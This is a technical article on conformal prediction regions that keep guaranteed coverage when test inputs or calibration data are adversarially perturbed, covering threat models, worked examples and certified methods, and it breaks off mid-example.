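# Prediction regions with guaranteed coverage when test inputs may be adversarially perturbed

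## How prediction regions are calibrated and why a perturbed input breaks them

A prediction region is a set of possible answers that a statistical method returns instead of a single guess. It might be {cat, dog} for a photograph, or the interval from 14 to 19 degrees for tomorrow's temperature. Such a set is useful if it contains the true answer with a known probability, say 90%, and is small enough to act on. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that meets the first condition for any predictive model, however poor, and any distribution of data. Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik described an early form of it in 1998 (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*).

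The coverage probability holds only if new inputs come from the same process as the examples used to calibrate the method. An adversary can violate this condition by altering an input before it reaches the model, for instance by adding imperceptible noise to a photograph. In *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) measured the resulting loss of coverage and proposed the first conformal method with a guarantee against such an adversary.

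### From a model to a region

Most people who use conformal prediction use the split version, which Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2002. It splits the data into one part that trains the model and another that calibrates the regions. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the procedure, starting from a trained model, as follows.

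1. Choose a score s(x, y), a number for how badly the candidate answer y fits the input x. Higher is worse. For a classifier the simplest choice is one minus the probability that the model assigns to label y.
2. Take a calibration set of n labelled examples that played no part in training, and compute the score of each example with its true label.
3. Sort these n scores from smallest to largest and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Here α is the permitted miss rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
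4. For a new input x, return the region C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q}, that is, every candidate whose score does not exceed the threshold.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k = ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 calibration scores. If that score is 0.62, the region includes every label with a probability of at least 0.38. For a photograph to which the model assigns probabilities of 0.55 for cat, 0.40 for dog and 0.05 for fox, the region is {cat, dog}. If the model instead assigns 0.97 to cat, the region is {cat}. No region can hold three labels, because their probabilities would sum to more than 1. If no label reaches 0.38, the region is empty. The method permits this because the guarantee concerns an average over many inputs.

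The same method works for numerical outcomes. If the score is |y − f(x)|, the distance between the outcome and the model's forecast, the region is the interval f(x) ± q.

### Why the true answer lands in the region

Coverage is the probability that the region contains the true outcome. The proof that coverage is at least 1 − α assumes exchangeability. Random quantities are exchangeable if reordering them never changes their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool.

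Assume that the 99 calibration examples and the one test example, each an input with its true label, are exchangeable. The model was finished before calibration began, so the score is a fixed function, and applying it to exchangeable examples gives exchangeable scores. The 99 calibration scores are known, but the test score is not, because the test label is unknown. If there are no ties, the test score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (smallest) to 100 (largest) among all the scores, so it has rank 90 or lower with probability 90/100.

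It remains to connect that rank to the region. By construction the region contains the true label exactly when the test score is at most q, the 90th smallest calibration score. That happens exactly when at most 89 calibration scores lie below the test score, which is the same as the test score having rank 90 or lower among all 100. In general, then,

P(Y ∈ C(X)) = P(s(X, Y) ≤ q) = k/(n + 1) = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

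In the example the coverage is exactly 0.9. Rounding up can add at most 1/(n + 1), and ties can only push coverage higher.

The rule uses n + 1 because the test score is ranked along with the n calibration scores. With α = 0.1 and 100 calibration examples, the rule picks the 91st smallest score, because the 90th would give only 90/101, or about 0.891, which is below the 0.9 target. With very few examples, the required rank can exceed the number of scores. For n = 8 and the same α, the rule requires the 9th smallest of 8 scores, so the threshold is infinite and the method returns the trivial region, which contains every possible answer.

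The argument does not depend on the quality of the model. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even random noise used as scores gives valid coverage, because the region becomes a random sample of the labels, large enough to contain the right one 90% of the time. A good model gives smaller regions. However, the model must be finished before calibration, and the calibration examples must be ones it has never seen, because a model typically fits its own training data too well and the scores there are too low.

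The coverage is also marginal, meaning that the 90% is an average over calibration sets and test inputs together. It is not guaranteed for any particular input or group of inputs, and coverage varies from one calibration set to another. For independent draws without ties, the long-run coverage from a single set of 99 calibration examples follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with mean 0.9 and a standard deviation of about 0.03. A user could therefore easily get coverage of 0.87 even when no inputs are perturbed.

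### Perturbed inputs and robust coverage

The clean input x is drawn from the data distribution, and the perturbed input x̃ is the altered version that reaches the model. The perturbation set B(x) contains every input that the adversary may substitute for x. It is often a ball, which contains all inputs within distance r of x in some norm. For images, one example is the Euclidean (ℓ2) norm of the difference in pixel values. The perturbed input keeps the true label of the clean input, so a cat image with faint noise added is still labeled "cat".

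A method has robust coverage if

P(Y ∈ C(x̃) for every x̃ ∈ B(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

*Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction* (Ghosh, Shi and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition, with an ℓ2 ball as the perturbation set. Because "for every" is inside the probability, an example counts as covered only if no permitted perturbation can push the true label out of the prediction region. The adversary may therefore look at the image and its label before choosing a perturbation. Gendler and colleagues instead require coverage of at least 1 − α at the perturbed input for any attack of bounded size. The two requirements are equivalent when the attack can be tailored to each example, since such an attacker picks a harmful perturbation whenever one exists.

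The trivial region has perfect robust coverage, so a coverage figure means little without the size of the regions next to it.

Coverage also doesn't measure how bad a miss is. A loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction or decision is, given the true outcome, so it can distinguish a near miss from a disaster. For example, with the loss |a − y|, acting on a forecast of a = 20 when the truth is y = 23 gives a loss of 3.

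### The step that fails

Perturbing the test input breaks one step of the proof. The test score is no longer equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, because someone has altered the test input to raise its score, while the 99 calibration inputs are unchanged. The region still contains the true label exactly when that label's score is at most 0.62, the threshold is still the 90th smallest calibration score, and the calibration scores are still exchangeable with one another.

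Suppose a classifier assigns a clean cat photograph a probability of 0.55 for "cat", giving a score of 0.45, which is below the threshold. An adversary then perturbs the photograph so that the probability falls to 0.30. The score rises to 0.70, above the threshold, so the prediction region no longer includes "cat". No one could have predicted this from the calibration data, because calibration ended before the adversary acted.

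*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026), a paper on detecting network attacks, describes the same failure in terms of distributions. Coverage is the fraction of true-label scores at or below the threshold. If an attack shifts the whole distribution of those scores upward while the threshold stays fixed, coverage falls. If the attack drives the true label's probability close to zero on nearly every input, coverage also goes to zero, so in general it has no lower bound above zero. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, also identify exchangeability as the weak point.

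A floor appears once something limits how far the score can move. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most that its output can change per unit of change in its argument. It always belongs to a particular function and a particular argument, here the score as a function of the input. If that constant is 2, a perturbation of length 0.06 moves the score by at most 0.12. Every test label with a clean score of 0.50 or less then stays in the region, and if 81 of the 99 calibration scores are at most 0.50, coverage under attack should be no worse than about 0.81. Gendler and colleagues derived a bound of this kind for the ordinary method. Its value depends on the calibration scores, so a user learns it only after calibrating. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) contains a later version that holds for all perturbation sizes simultaneously. (To get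 back to 90% rather than merely know the shortfall, one can raise the threshold by the same 0.12.)

A more accurate model doesn't restore the step of the proof that perturbation breaks, because the proof never relied on accuracy. It may not help in practice either. A more accurate model typically has lower calibration scores, which lower the threshold too. Calibration thus turns the extra accuracy into smaller regions and keeps the clean miss rate near 10%, so the true label's score may be no further from the threshold than before. A model whose scores barely change under perturbation would help, but that is a different property from accuracy on clean data.

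### From 90% to about 30%

Gendler and colleagues gave the first demonstration, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and VGG-19, a well-known older image-recognition network. They trained the network on the 50,000 training images and randomly split the other 10,000 into equal halves for calibration and testing, repeating the split 50 times. The score was one minus the class probability. The ordinary method reached its target coverage of 90% on clean test images, but its coverage fell to about 30% on attacked images.

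The attack was white-box projected gradient descent, in which the attacker has the network and can compute gradients through it. Starting from the clean image, the attacker finds the small pixel change that most increases the network's error, takes a step in that direction, and repeats. Whenever the altered image leaves the permitted ball, the attacker moves it back to the nearest point inside. The ball had an ℓ2 radius of 0.125. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a perturbation of that length, spread evenly, would change each number by about 0.002 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

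VGG-19 was no special case. With ResNet networks, another common design, coverage under attack was 27.27% on CIFAR-10, 29.24% on CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) and 38.02% on the much larger ImageNet collection, where the radius was 0.25. Gendler and colleagues also report how often each network's top guess was right, before and after the attack:

| Network | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
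|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 89.94% | 26.7% | 71.03% | 12.19% |
| VGG | 93.1% | 54.96% | 72.17% | 23.12% |
| DenseNet | 95.42% | 23.28% | 77.07% | 4.29% |

In both datasets, DenseNet was the most accurate of the three architectures on clean images and the least accurate on attacked ones. Coverage under attack hardly differed among the three.

In the VGG row, the network under attack still ranked the correct label first on 55% of CIFAR-10 images, but the region contained that label only about 30% of the time. On roughly a quarter of the attacked images, therefore, the region left out a correct top guess, and it must have been empty because every other label had a lower probability. This can happen because the network is 93% accurate on clean images. To bring coverage down to the 90% target, calibration has to set a threshold so strict that some correct top guesses fail it. An attacker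 can therefore cause a miss by making the network less confident, without changing its top guess.

How far coverage falls depends heavily on the radius and the model. In *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024), the same kind of attack with an ℓ2 radius of only 0.03 reduced the ordinary method's coverage on CIFAR-10 to 87.8%, with an average of 1.72 labels per region. On CIFAR-100, at radius 0.02, coverage was 89.0%. These shortfalls are well beyond the uncertainty over 50 random splits, which was about 0.2 percentage points, but a user could tolerate them. The 30% figure comes from one radius and a handful of networks, so it doesn't show how far coverage falls under attack in general.

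Region size is a poor indicator of an attack. In the ResNet experiments of Gendler and colleagues, the ordinary method's regions had about the same average size on attacked images as on clean ones, but contained the correct answer less often. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* reports a clearer example from a regression test, which predicted the total reward that simulated agents would collect in a pursuit game. As the permitted change to each input coordinate grew from 0.01 to 0.04, coverage fell from 87.1% to 74.5%, while the average interval length rose only from 0.480 to 0.490. An attacker may also target region size directly.

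## Specifying what the adversary may do and what is to be guaranteed

Constructing a prediction region that remains valid under attack requires two prior decisions: which inputs the adversary may substitute, and what must still be true afterwards. The second is easy to overlook because "90% coverage under attack" sounds complete, but it leaves open whether the adversary chooses the input before or after the method draws its random numbers. The same region can have 90% coverage if the adversary chooses before the draw and none if it chooses after.

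### What the adversary may change

For numerical inputs such as images, the usual perturbation set is a norm ball. If δ = x̃ − x is the list of changes to the input, its ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, its ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and its ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change.

The same radius can describe very different adversaries. For the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 0.125 permits the following:

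| Norm | Largest change to one number, the rest untouched | Change to every number at once |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0.125 | 0.00004 |
| ℓ2 | 0.125 | 0.0023 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.125 | 0.125 |

An ℓ1 ball suits an attacker who tampers with a few numbers, and an ℓ∞ ball suits one who can change the whole image slightly. A guarantee for one norm carries over to another, but it often needs a much larger radius. For an image with 3,072 values, covering an ℓ∞ attacker with a radius of 0.01 takes an ℓ2 guarantee with a radius of 0.01 × √3072, or about 0.55. That is more than four times the radius at which Gendler and colleagues saw ordinary coverage fall to about 30%.

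The radius should reflect what an attacker could do without changing the correct label. If the ball around a cat photograph includes photographs of dogs, the assumption that the perturbation preserves the label is false. The radius also limits the choice of method. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) notes that methods that analyse the network itself work at ℓ2 radii around 0.02, whereas methods that use random noise work at around 0.25.

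Some inputs are lists of zeros and ones, such as a record of which system functions a program calls. The adversary changes these by flipping bits, and it makes sense to set separate budgets for additions (a 0 becomes a 1) and deletions (a 1 becomes a 0). A malware author can easily add harmless function calls but can't remove the ones the program needs, so the budgets might be ten additions and no deletions. For text, the adversary instead inserts and deletes words or tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

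### Working back from the received input

The ball B(x) has the clean input at its centre, and the defender never sees the clean input at test time. The defender sees x̃ and has to work out which clean inputs could have led to it. These form the inverse ball:

B⁻¹(x̃) = {x : x̃ ∈ B(x)}.

For norm balls the distinction makes no difference, since x̃ is within r of x if and only if x is within r of x̃. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) points out that this symmetry doesn't hold in general. For bit flips, the budgets for adding and deleting bits swap when we work back from the received input to the clean one. If the malware author could add up to ten calls and delete none, the clean program is the received one with up to ten calls removed. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, a paper on robustness checks for classifiers that need less computation,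 Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) note that for text, the inverse of inserting tokens is deleting them.

The two balls can differ enormously in size. Suppose a spammer inserts two words into an 18-word message, using a vocabulary of 50,000 words. About 475 billion messages could result. The filter receives one of them, and at most 190 messages could have been the original, one for each way of deleting two of the 20 words. A defender who mistakenly applied the spammer's moves to the received message would examine 22-word messages. The original would not be among them, so a certified bound over those messages could be correct and still give no protection.

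A method that accounts for the perturbation during calibration starts from clean inputs, so it uses B(x), the ball of perturbed inputs the adversary could produce from x. If the method instead accounts for it at test time, it has only the perturbed input x̃ and must use B⁻¹(x̃), the set of clean inputs from which the adversary could have produced x̃.

### Who moves last

Most methods achieve robust coverage by containment, meaning that the robust region at every permitted x̃ includes everything the ordinary region includes at the clean x. The robust region therefore contains the true label whenever the ordinary region at x does, so the 90% guarantee still holds under attack. It holds even if the adversary chooses the perturbation last, knowing the model, the calibration data, the threshold, the clean input and its label, because containment holds for every calibration set and every permitted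 perturbation.

This reasoning assumes that the region is a fixed function of the input. In the single-sample smoothing method of Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), the system adds random noise to the input before computing the region, so a given input has only some probability of getting a region with the true label in it. Their guarantee is about that probability:

E[ min over x̃ ∈ B(X) of P_noise(Y ∈ C(x̃)) ] ≥ 1 − α.

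The adversary now chooses x̃ before the noise is drawn. To see how much the order matters, suppose there are ten equally likely noise draws and ten permitted perturbations, and each perturbation causes a miss for exactly one draw, with no two perturbations sharing a draw. Coverage is 90% whichever perturbation the adversary picks before the draw, but an adversary who knows the draw can pick the perturbation that causes a miss, which reduces coverage to zero. Zargarbashi and colleagues also say that the adversary can break coverage if the noise is fixed.

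This guarantee still holds if the adversary knows the calibration data and the noise added to them, because the proof fixes both before it considers any perturbation. Only the noise for the test input must stay unknown. The threat model in the 2026 paper is similar and gives the adversary full access to the model and the clean input. The system draws fresh noise for every query, so there is no permanent secret to protect. But fresh noise helps an adversary who can resubmit the same input. If the region contains the true label in 90% of draws, 20 submissions produce at least one miss with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

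A weaker guarantee requires coverage for most perturbations but not all. Ghosh and colleagues proposed a version of this, which *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) describes as an alternative to worst-case attacks. The perturbation is drawn at random from a chosen distribution over the ball, and the region must contain the true label with probability 1 − α over both that draw and the data. This suits perturbations that nobody chooses, such as those from sensor noise or careless handling. It is risky against an attacker who knows the model, because the perturbations that cause misses may fill only 1% of the ball, but an attacker who can follow the model's gradients will probably try those first.

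For the same region, these three coverage figures always come in the same order:

P(Y ∈ C(x̃) for every x̃) ≤ E[min over x̃ of P_noise(Y ∈ C(x̃))] ≤ P(Y ∈ C(x̃) for a random x̃).

So a method that reaches 90% in the strictest sense also reaches it in the other two. In all of them the clean test example must still be exchangeable with the calibration examples, though the perturbed one need not be. If the data have also drifted since calibration, the 90% has no basis even before the attack. (A specification may also limit an expected loss instead of the miss rate, which calls for a somewhat different calibration rule.)

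### One calibration set, or the average over many

The guarantees so far are marginal, but most users calibrate once and keep the threshold for a long time. With 99 independent calibration scores and the 90th smallest as the threshold, long-run coverage is below 90% for about 46% of calibration sets, even without an attack.

A calibration-conditional guarantee has two probabilities. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the coverage obtained with that particular set is at least 1 − α. (This δ is a probability, unrelated to the perturbation above.) Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, give a robust version. Their subject is control systems, where the "perturbation" is the change in a model's error when the controller changes, but the result holds for any score that an adversary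 can raise by at most a known amount M. One replaces α with the stricter level

ᾱ = α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

takes the k-th smallest calibration score with k = ⌈(1 − ᾱ)n⌉, and adds M. The scores must be independent draws from one distribution, which is slightly more than exchangeability. The square root allows for bad luck. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fraction of calibration scores below any cut-off exceeds the true probability by no more than this amount.

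The formula works only if ᾱ is positive, which takes a fair amount of data. For α = δ = 0.1:

| n | √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) | ᾱ | Rank k | Rank for the marginal guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.108 | −0.008 | none | 90 |
| 116 | 0.0996 | 0.0004 | 116 | 106 |
| 1,000 | 0.034 | 0.066 | 934 | 901 |
| 10,000 | 0.011 | 0.089 | 9,108 | 9,001 |

A valid threshold requires at least 116 calibration examples, so 99 are too few. With exactly 116, the threshold is the largest calibration score. With 1,000, it is the 934th smallest score instead of the 901st, a modest increase in rank.

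The formula is more conservative than necessary. For independent scores without ties, one can instead choose the rank from the exact Beta distribution of coverage. With n = 99, the 94th smallest score gives coverage of at least 0.9 for about 94% of calibration sets, and with n = 1,000 the 913th is enough. So 99 examples are enough to meet the goal, even though the formula requires more. This method also works under attack, because adding M to the threshold offsets the adversary's effect whatever the rank.

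### Replacing some inputs outright

A norm ball describes an adversary who changes every input a little. Another kind of adversary can change only some inputs, but without limit, for example by taking over one camera in twenty and sending any picture. Let ρ be the fraction of test inputs that this adversary replaces, and assume the worst case, in which every replacement causes a miss.

If chance decides which inputs the adversary gets to replace, independently of everything else, a test example is still covered when it escapes replacement and the ordinary region contains its label. Coverage is therefore at least

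(1 − ρ)(1 − α).

For ρ = 0.05 and α = 0.1 this is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. If the adversary can choose the inputs, no replacement goes to waste on an example that the region would have missed anyway. The best guarantee is then

P(covered and not replaced) ≥ P(covered) − P(replaced) ≥ 1 − α − ρ,

which is 0.85. Out of 1,000 test inputs, the region covers 900 before the attack. Fifty random replacements hit about 45 of these and leave 855, while fifty chosen ones leave 850.

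The gap is small because the region already misses few examples. Restoring 90% coverage requires calibrating to 0.9/0.95, or about 94.7%, against random replacement and to 95% against chosen replacement. In both cases, the required level reaches 100% when ρ = α. If an adversary can replace a tenth of the inputs, a defender who allows a 10% miss rate must therefore return the trivial region.

### A small shift for every score and a large one for a few

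Real disturbances may change every input slightly and a few inputs greatly. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) handles both kinds of change at once. It specifies an ambiguity set, a collection of distributions from which the test data might come, instead of a perturbation set around each input.

The Lévy–Prokhorov ambiguity set, applied here to scores, has two parameters, a shift m and a fraction ρ. It contains every distribution that can be reached from the clean distribution of true-label scores by moving every score by at most m and then moving up to a fraction ρ of them anywhere. The choice of which scores to move anywhere may depend on the scores themselves, so ρ corresponds to the adversary who chooses the inputs. The set can also be defined over whole examples, meaning inputs together with their labels. If the score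 has Lipschitz constant L in the example, a shift of size r in the examples becomes a shift of at most m = L × r in the scores, and ρ stays the same.

With the problem reduced to one dimension, the worst case has a simple form. Let F(q) be the probability that a clean true-label score is at most q. A score that was at most q − m stays at or below q after the small shift, unless it belongs to the fraction ρ that moved far. The worst-case coverage of threshold q is therefore

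F(q − m) − ρ.

In reverse, the threshold that guarantees coverage 1 − α is the worst-case quantile,

(the 1 − α + ρ quantile of the clean scores) + m.

The parameter ρ shifts the quantile, and m is then added to the result. Aolaritei and colleagues prove that some distributions in the set come arbitrarily close to both values, so neither formula can be improved without further assumptions.

In the running example the threshold was 0.62 and about 81% of clean scores were at most 0.50. With m = 0.12 and ρ = 0.05, worst-case coverage falls to about 0.81 − 0.05 = 0.76. To repair it with 99 calibration scores, one takes the 95th smallest score and adds 0.12. The guarantee is then 95/100 − 0.05 = 0.90. (The finite-sample correction in the paper is slightly more cautious and picks the 96th.)

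The Lévy–Prokhorov set has two familiar special cases. With m = 0, it contains all distributions within total variation distance ρ of the clean one, where total variation is the smallest fraction of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. With ρ = 0, it is a ball in the ∞-Wasserstein distance, in which no score moves by more than m, and this matches the norm-ball adversary. Total variation alone describes that adversary poorly. If an attacker alters every image imperceptibly, the clean and attacked distributions may share no images, and the total variation distance between them is then 1. The standard ambiguity sets based on f-divergences exclude inputs that had probability zero under the clean distribution. The Lévy–Prokhorov set allows them, which matters because an attacked image is often one that no camera would produce.

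Aolaritei and colleagues tested the Lévy–Prokhorov method with random disturbances on MNIST (handwritten digits) and ImageNet. They added uniform noise between −u and u to every pixel value and swapped a fraction p of the test labels for a neighbouring label. They rescaled the images so that u = 1 is one standard deviation of the pixel values, and raised the two settings together from p = 0.01 and u = 0.25 to p = 0.05 and u = 1. Over 30 random splits, the ordinary method lost more coverage at each step, while the Lévy–Prokhorov method's coverage stayed at or above 90%. Its regions were about the same size as those of a competing method based on an f-divergence on ImageNet, and clearly smaller on MNIST.

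The weak point is the choice of m. The theory calls for a Lipschitz constant of the score, but a global constant gave a loose bound, so the experiments use a value of 2 because it gave valid coverage at all the noise levels tested. This shows coverage under random noise but doesn't guarantee it against an attacker. Choosing m is also a problem on the third dataset, iWildCam, which has wildlife-camera photographs of 182 classes, with test cameras in new positions. Several combinations of m and ρ reached 90% coverage with about 7 classes per region, but finding them took labelled test data, so a user with only calibration data would have to guess.

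One can also limit the average distance that scores move. *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) bounds the change in coverage by √(2DW), where W is that average distance (the 1-Wasserstein distance) and D is the highest density of the clean scores. With D = 2 and W = 0.01, the bound is 0.2, and an adversary can achieve it. If the density just below the threshold is 2, the scores within 0.1 below the threshold make up 20% of the total, and pushing them all just past it changes scores by only 0.01 on average. If no single score could move by more than 0.01, the loss of coverage would be at most 0.02. An average limit therefore allows a much larger loss than a per-input limit of the same size, because the adversary can move the scores near the threshold further and leave the rest unchanged.

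### Corrupted calibration data

Altering test inputs is called evasion, and altering the training or calibration data is called poisoning. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* notes that most work on reliable conformal prediction leaves out poisoning. The two need separate treatment because the same fraction of bad data does different damage in each case.

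Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, analyse a classic model from robust statistics, Huber contamination. Each calibration example comes from the target distribution with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary distribution with probability ε, independently of the others. The test example is clean. The miss rate is then at most

α/(1 − ε).

For α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05 this is about 0.105, so coverage is at least 0.895, compared with 0.85 or 0.855 when the same fraction of the test inputs is bad. Coverage falls less because a bad calibration score only shifts the threshold a little, whereas a bad test input is a miss. For example, if 50 of 1,000 calibration scores are fake, they do the most harm when they are all very low, since they then pull the threshold down. About 100 scores still lie above the threshold, all from the 950 genuine examples,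 so a clean test example exceeds it with probability of about 100/950.

As with test inputs, the guarantee depends on who picks which examples are corrupted. In the Huber model, the adversary designs the fake examples, but they are placed at random. An adversary who could choose which 50 genuine scores to overwrite would do the most damage by replacing the 50 highest with low ones. The threshold would then fall to about the 850th lowest of the original 1,000 scores, and the miss rate would rise to about 15%, or α + ε.

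The bound α/(1 − ε) does not apply to contaminated test inputs, because its proof needs the calibration distribution to be a mixture that includes the test distribution. If 5% of the test inputs are of a kind that never occurs in the calibration data, no such mixture exists and the bound gives no guarantee. Barber and colleagues have a second bound that covers this case and also dependent data. For independent examples, the loss of coverage is at most about twice the total variation distance between calibration and test examples. At a distance of 0.05, this bound guarantees coverage of about 0.80, which is weaker than the 0.85 from the direct argument.

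A defender may have to face both poisoning and evasion. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) handles them in separate steps. Against poisoning, the method finds a threshold high enough to keep the target coverage under the worst changes to the calibration data within a stated budget. Against evasion, it gives each label at test time the most favourable score that the label could have had at any clean input consistent with the received one. Neither step depends on the other, so the guarantees combine without a new proof. However, both steps enlarge the regions, because the higher threshold and the more favourable scores each let in more labels.

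## Building the region: bounding the score over all permitted perturbations

An attack on a test input raises the score of the true label, but the threshold set during calibration does not change. Most certified methods therefore bound how far the score could have moved and allow for that much when deciding which labels to include. They can apply this allowance to the threshold or to the test scores, and it can be the same for every input or different for each. The coverage proofs are the same whether the allowance comes from adding random noise to the input or from analysing the network.

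### One allowance for every input

Suppose that no permitted perturbation can raise any label's score by more than M:

s(x̃, y) ≤ s(x, y) + M for every clean input x, every x̃ ∈ B(x) and every label y.

Gendler and colleagues add M to the ordinary threshold q and return

C(x̃) = {y : s(x̃, y) ≤ q + M}.

The proof of robust coverage has two steps.

1. The clean test example is exchangeable with the calibration examples, so s(X, Y) ≤ q with probability at least 1 − α.
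2. Whenever s(X, Y) ≤ q, every x̃ ∈ B(X) satisfies s(x̃, Y) ≤ s(X, Y) + M ≤ q + M, so the region at x̃ contains Y.

Together these give

P(Y ∈ C(x̃) for every x̃ ∈ B(X)) ≥ P(s(X, Y) ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α.

Gendler and colleagues state the theorem for ℓ2 perturbations, but the proof uses nothing about the perturbation set except M. (It also doesn't share the error that *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* found in their companion theorem, the one about the coverage of the ordinary method under attack.)

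In the running example the threshold was 0.62, so a label needed a probability of at least 0.38. With M = 0.15 the threshold rises to 0.77 and the required probability falls to 0.23. Suppose the model assigns "cat" a probability of 0.40 for a photograph of a cat, and an attacker lowers this to 0.25. The score rises from 0.60 to 0.75, which is above the old threshold but below the new one, so only the new region still includes "cat".

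The attack described earlier, which lowered "cat" from 0.55 to 0.30, raised the score by 0.25, more than this M allows. The region would still include "cat" because 0.30 is above 0.23, but this M does not guarantee coverage against such attacks. If attacks can raise scores by 0.25, M must be at least 0.25.

| M | Threshold | Probability needed for entry | Most labels a region can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
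| 0 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 2 |
| 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 7 |
| 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 12 |
| 0.38 | 1.00 | 0 | all |

How much a given M enlarges the regions depends on the original threshold. For a better model with an ordinary threshold of 0.30, M = 0.15 would raise the threshold to 0.45. A label would then need a probability of at least 0.55 to be included, so no region could contain more than one label.

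Step 2 of the proof works for each calibration set separately, so M may depend on the calibration data as long as the bound holds. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use this in control, where the problem is circular because the margin for model error determines the controller and the controller determines which errors occur.

M can't be estimated from a handful of examples, because it has to hold for inputs that nobody has seen yet. Such a constant is generally unknown for modern neural networks, so Gendler and colleagues replace the score with a smoothed version whose M they can calculate.

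### Bounds for individual inputs

A single M has to cover the most fragile input. If most scores can rise by 0.05 and a few by 0.35, then M is 0.35 and every region pays for the few. Bounds that vary from input to input avoid this, and they come in two kinds, one for each end of the perturbation:

- a lower bound s↓(x̃, y), no greater than the lowest score that y has at any clean input x ∈ B⁻¹(x̃) that could have led to the received x̃;
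- an upper bound s↑(x, y), no less than the highest score that y can have at any x̃ ∈ B(x).

*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* builds one method from each, and calls them VRCP-I (for inference) and VRCP-C (for calibration).

**The test-side version** keeps the ordinary threshold q and gives each label the benefit of the doubt:

C_test(x̃) = {y : s↓(x̃, y) ≤ q}.

The proof follows the same steps as before. Suppose the ordinary region covers the clean example, so that s(X, Y) ≤ q. For any x̃ ∈ B(X), the clean input X is in B⁻¹(x̃), so s↓(x̃, Y) ≤ s(X, Y) ≤ q and the region at x̃ contains Y. Since the ordinary region covers the clean example with probability at least 1 − α, the test-side region has robust coverage of at least 1 − α.

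The statement "X is one of the members" relies on the inverse ball. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* writes B for both balls, which is harmless for the norm balls it considers. In the malware case, searching B instead of B⁻¹ could miss the clean program, and the argument would then fail.

When the bounds are exact, the test-side region is the union of the ordinary regions at all the clean inputs that could have produced x̃. No smaller region is guaranteed to contain the ordinary region at the true clean input, because any of those inputs might be the true one.

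**The calibration-side version** moves the allowance into the threshold. It computes an upper bound for each calibration example with its true label, takes the k-th smallest of these bounds as a new threshold q↑, and then scores test inputs in the normal way:

C_cal(x̃) = {y : s(x̃, y) ≤ q↑}.

This needs a different proof.

1. Let m(x, y) be the exact highest score of y over B(x). It is a fixed function of the example, so its values on the n calibration examples and the clean test example are exchangeable. The test value m(X, Y) is therefore at most the k-th smallest calibration value with probability at least 1 − α.
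2. Each upper bound is at least as large as the exact value it bounds, so q↑ is at least the k-th smallest exact value. Hence m(X, Y) ≤ q↑ with probability at least 1 − α.
3. Whenever m(X, Y) ≤ q↑, every x̃ ∈ B(X) has s(x̃, Y) ≤ m(X, Y) ≤ q↑, so the region contains Y.

The ball here is B because calibration starts from clean inputs. The proof uses a worst case for the test example, but nobody has to calculate it.

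Both versions also work for numerical outcomes. Suppose the score is |y − f(x)|, the threshold is 2.5 degrees and the forecast at the received input is 16.5, so the ordinary interval runs from 14 to 19. If the forecasts at the possible clean inputs range from 16.0 to 17.2, the test-side interval runs from 16.0 − 2.5 = 13.5 to 17.2 + 2.5 = 19.7. The calibration-side version finds the largest forecast error an attacker could cause on each calibration day, takes the k-th smallest of these errors, and extends the interval by that amount on either side of 16.5.

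### Five calibration points

The two versions can disagree. Here are five calibration examples whose scores are not equally easy to raise:

| Calibration example | Clean score | Highest score over its ball |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Five examples are too few for a finite threshold at 90% coverage, so we use α = 1/3, which gives k = ⌈6 × 2/3⌉ = 4. The test-side threshold is the fourth smallest clean score, 0.45. The calibration-side threshold is the fourth smallest value in the right-hand column, 0.55, which belongs to example 2, whose clean score was among the lowest.

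A photograph now arrives, with three possible labels:

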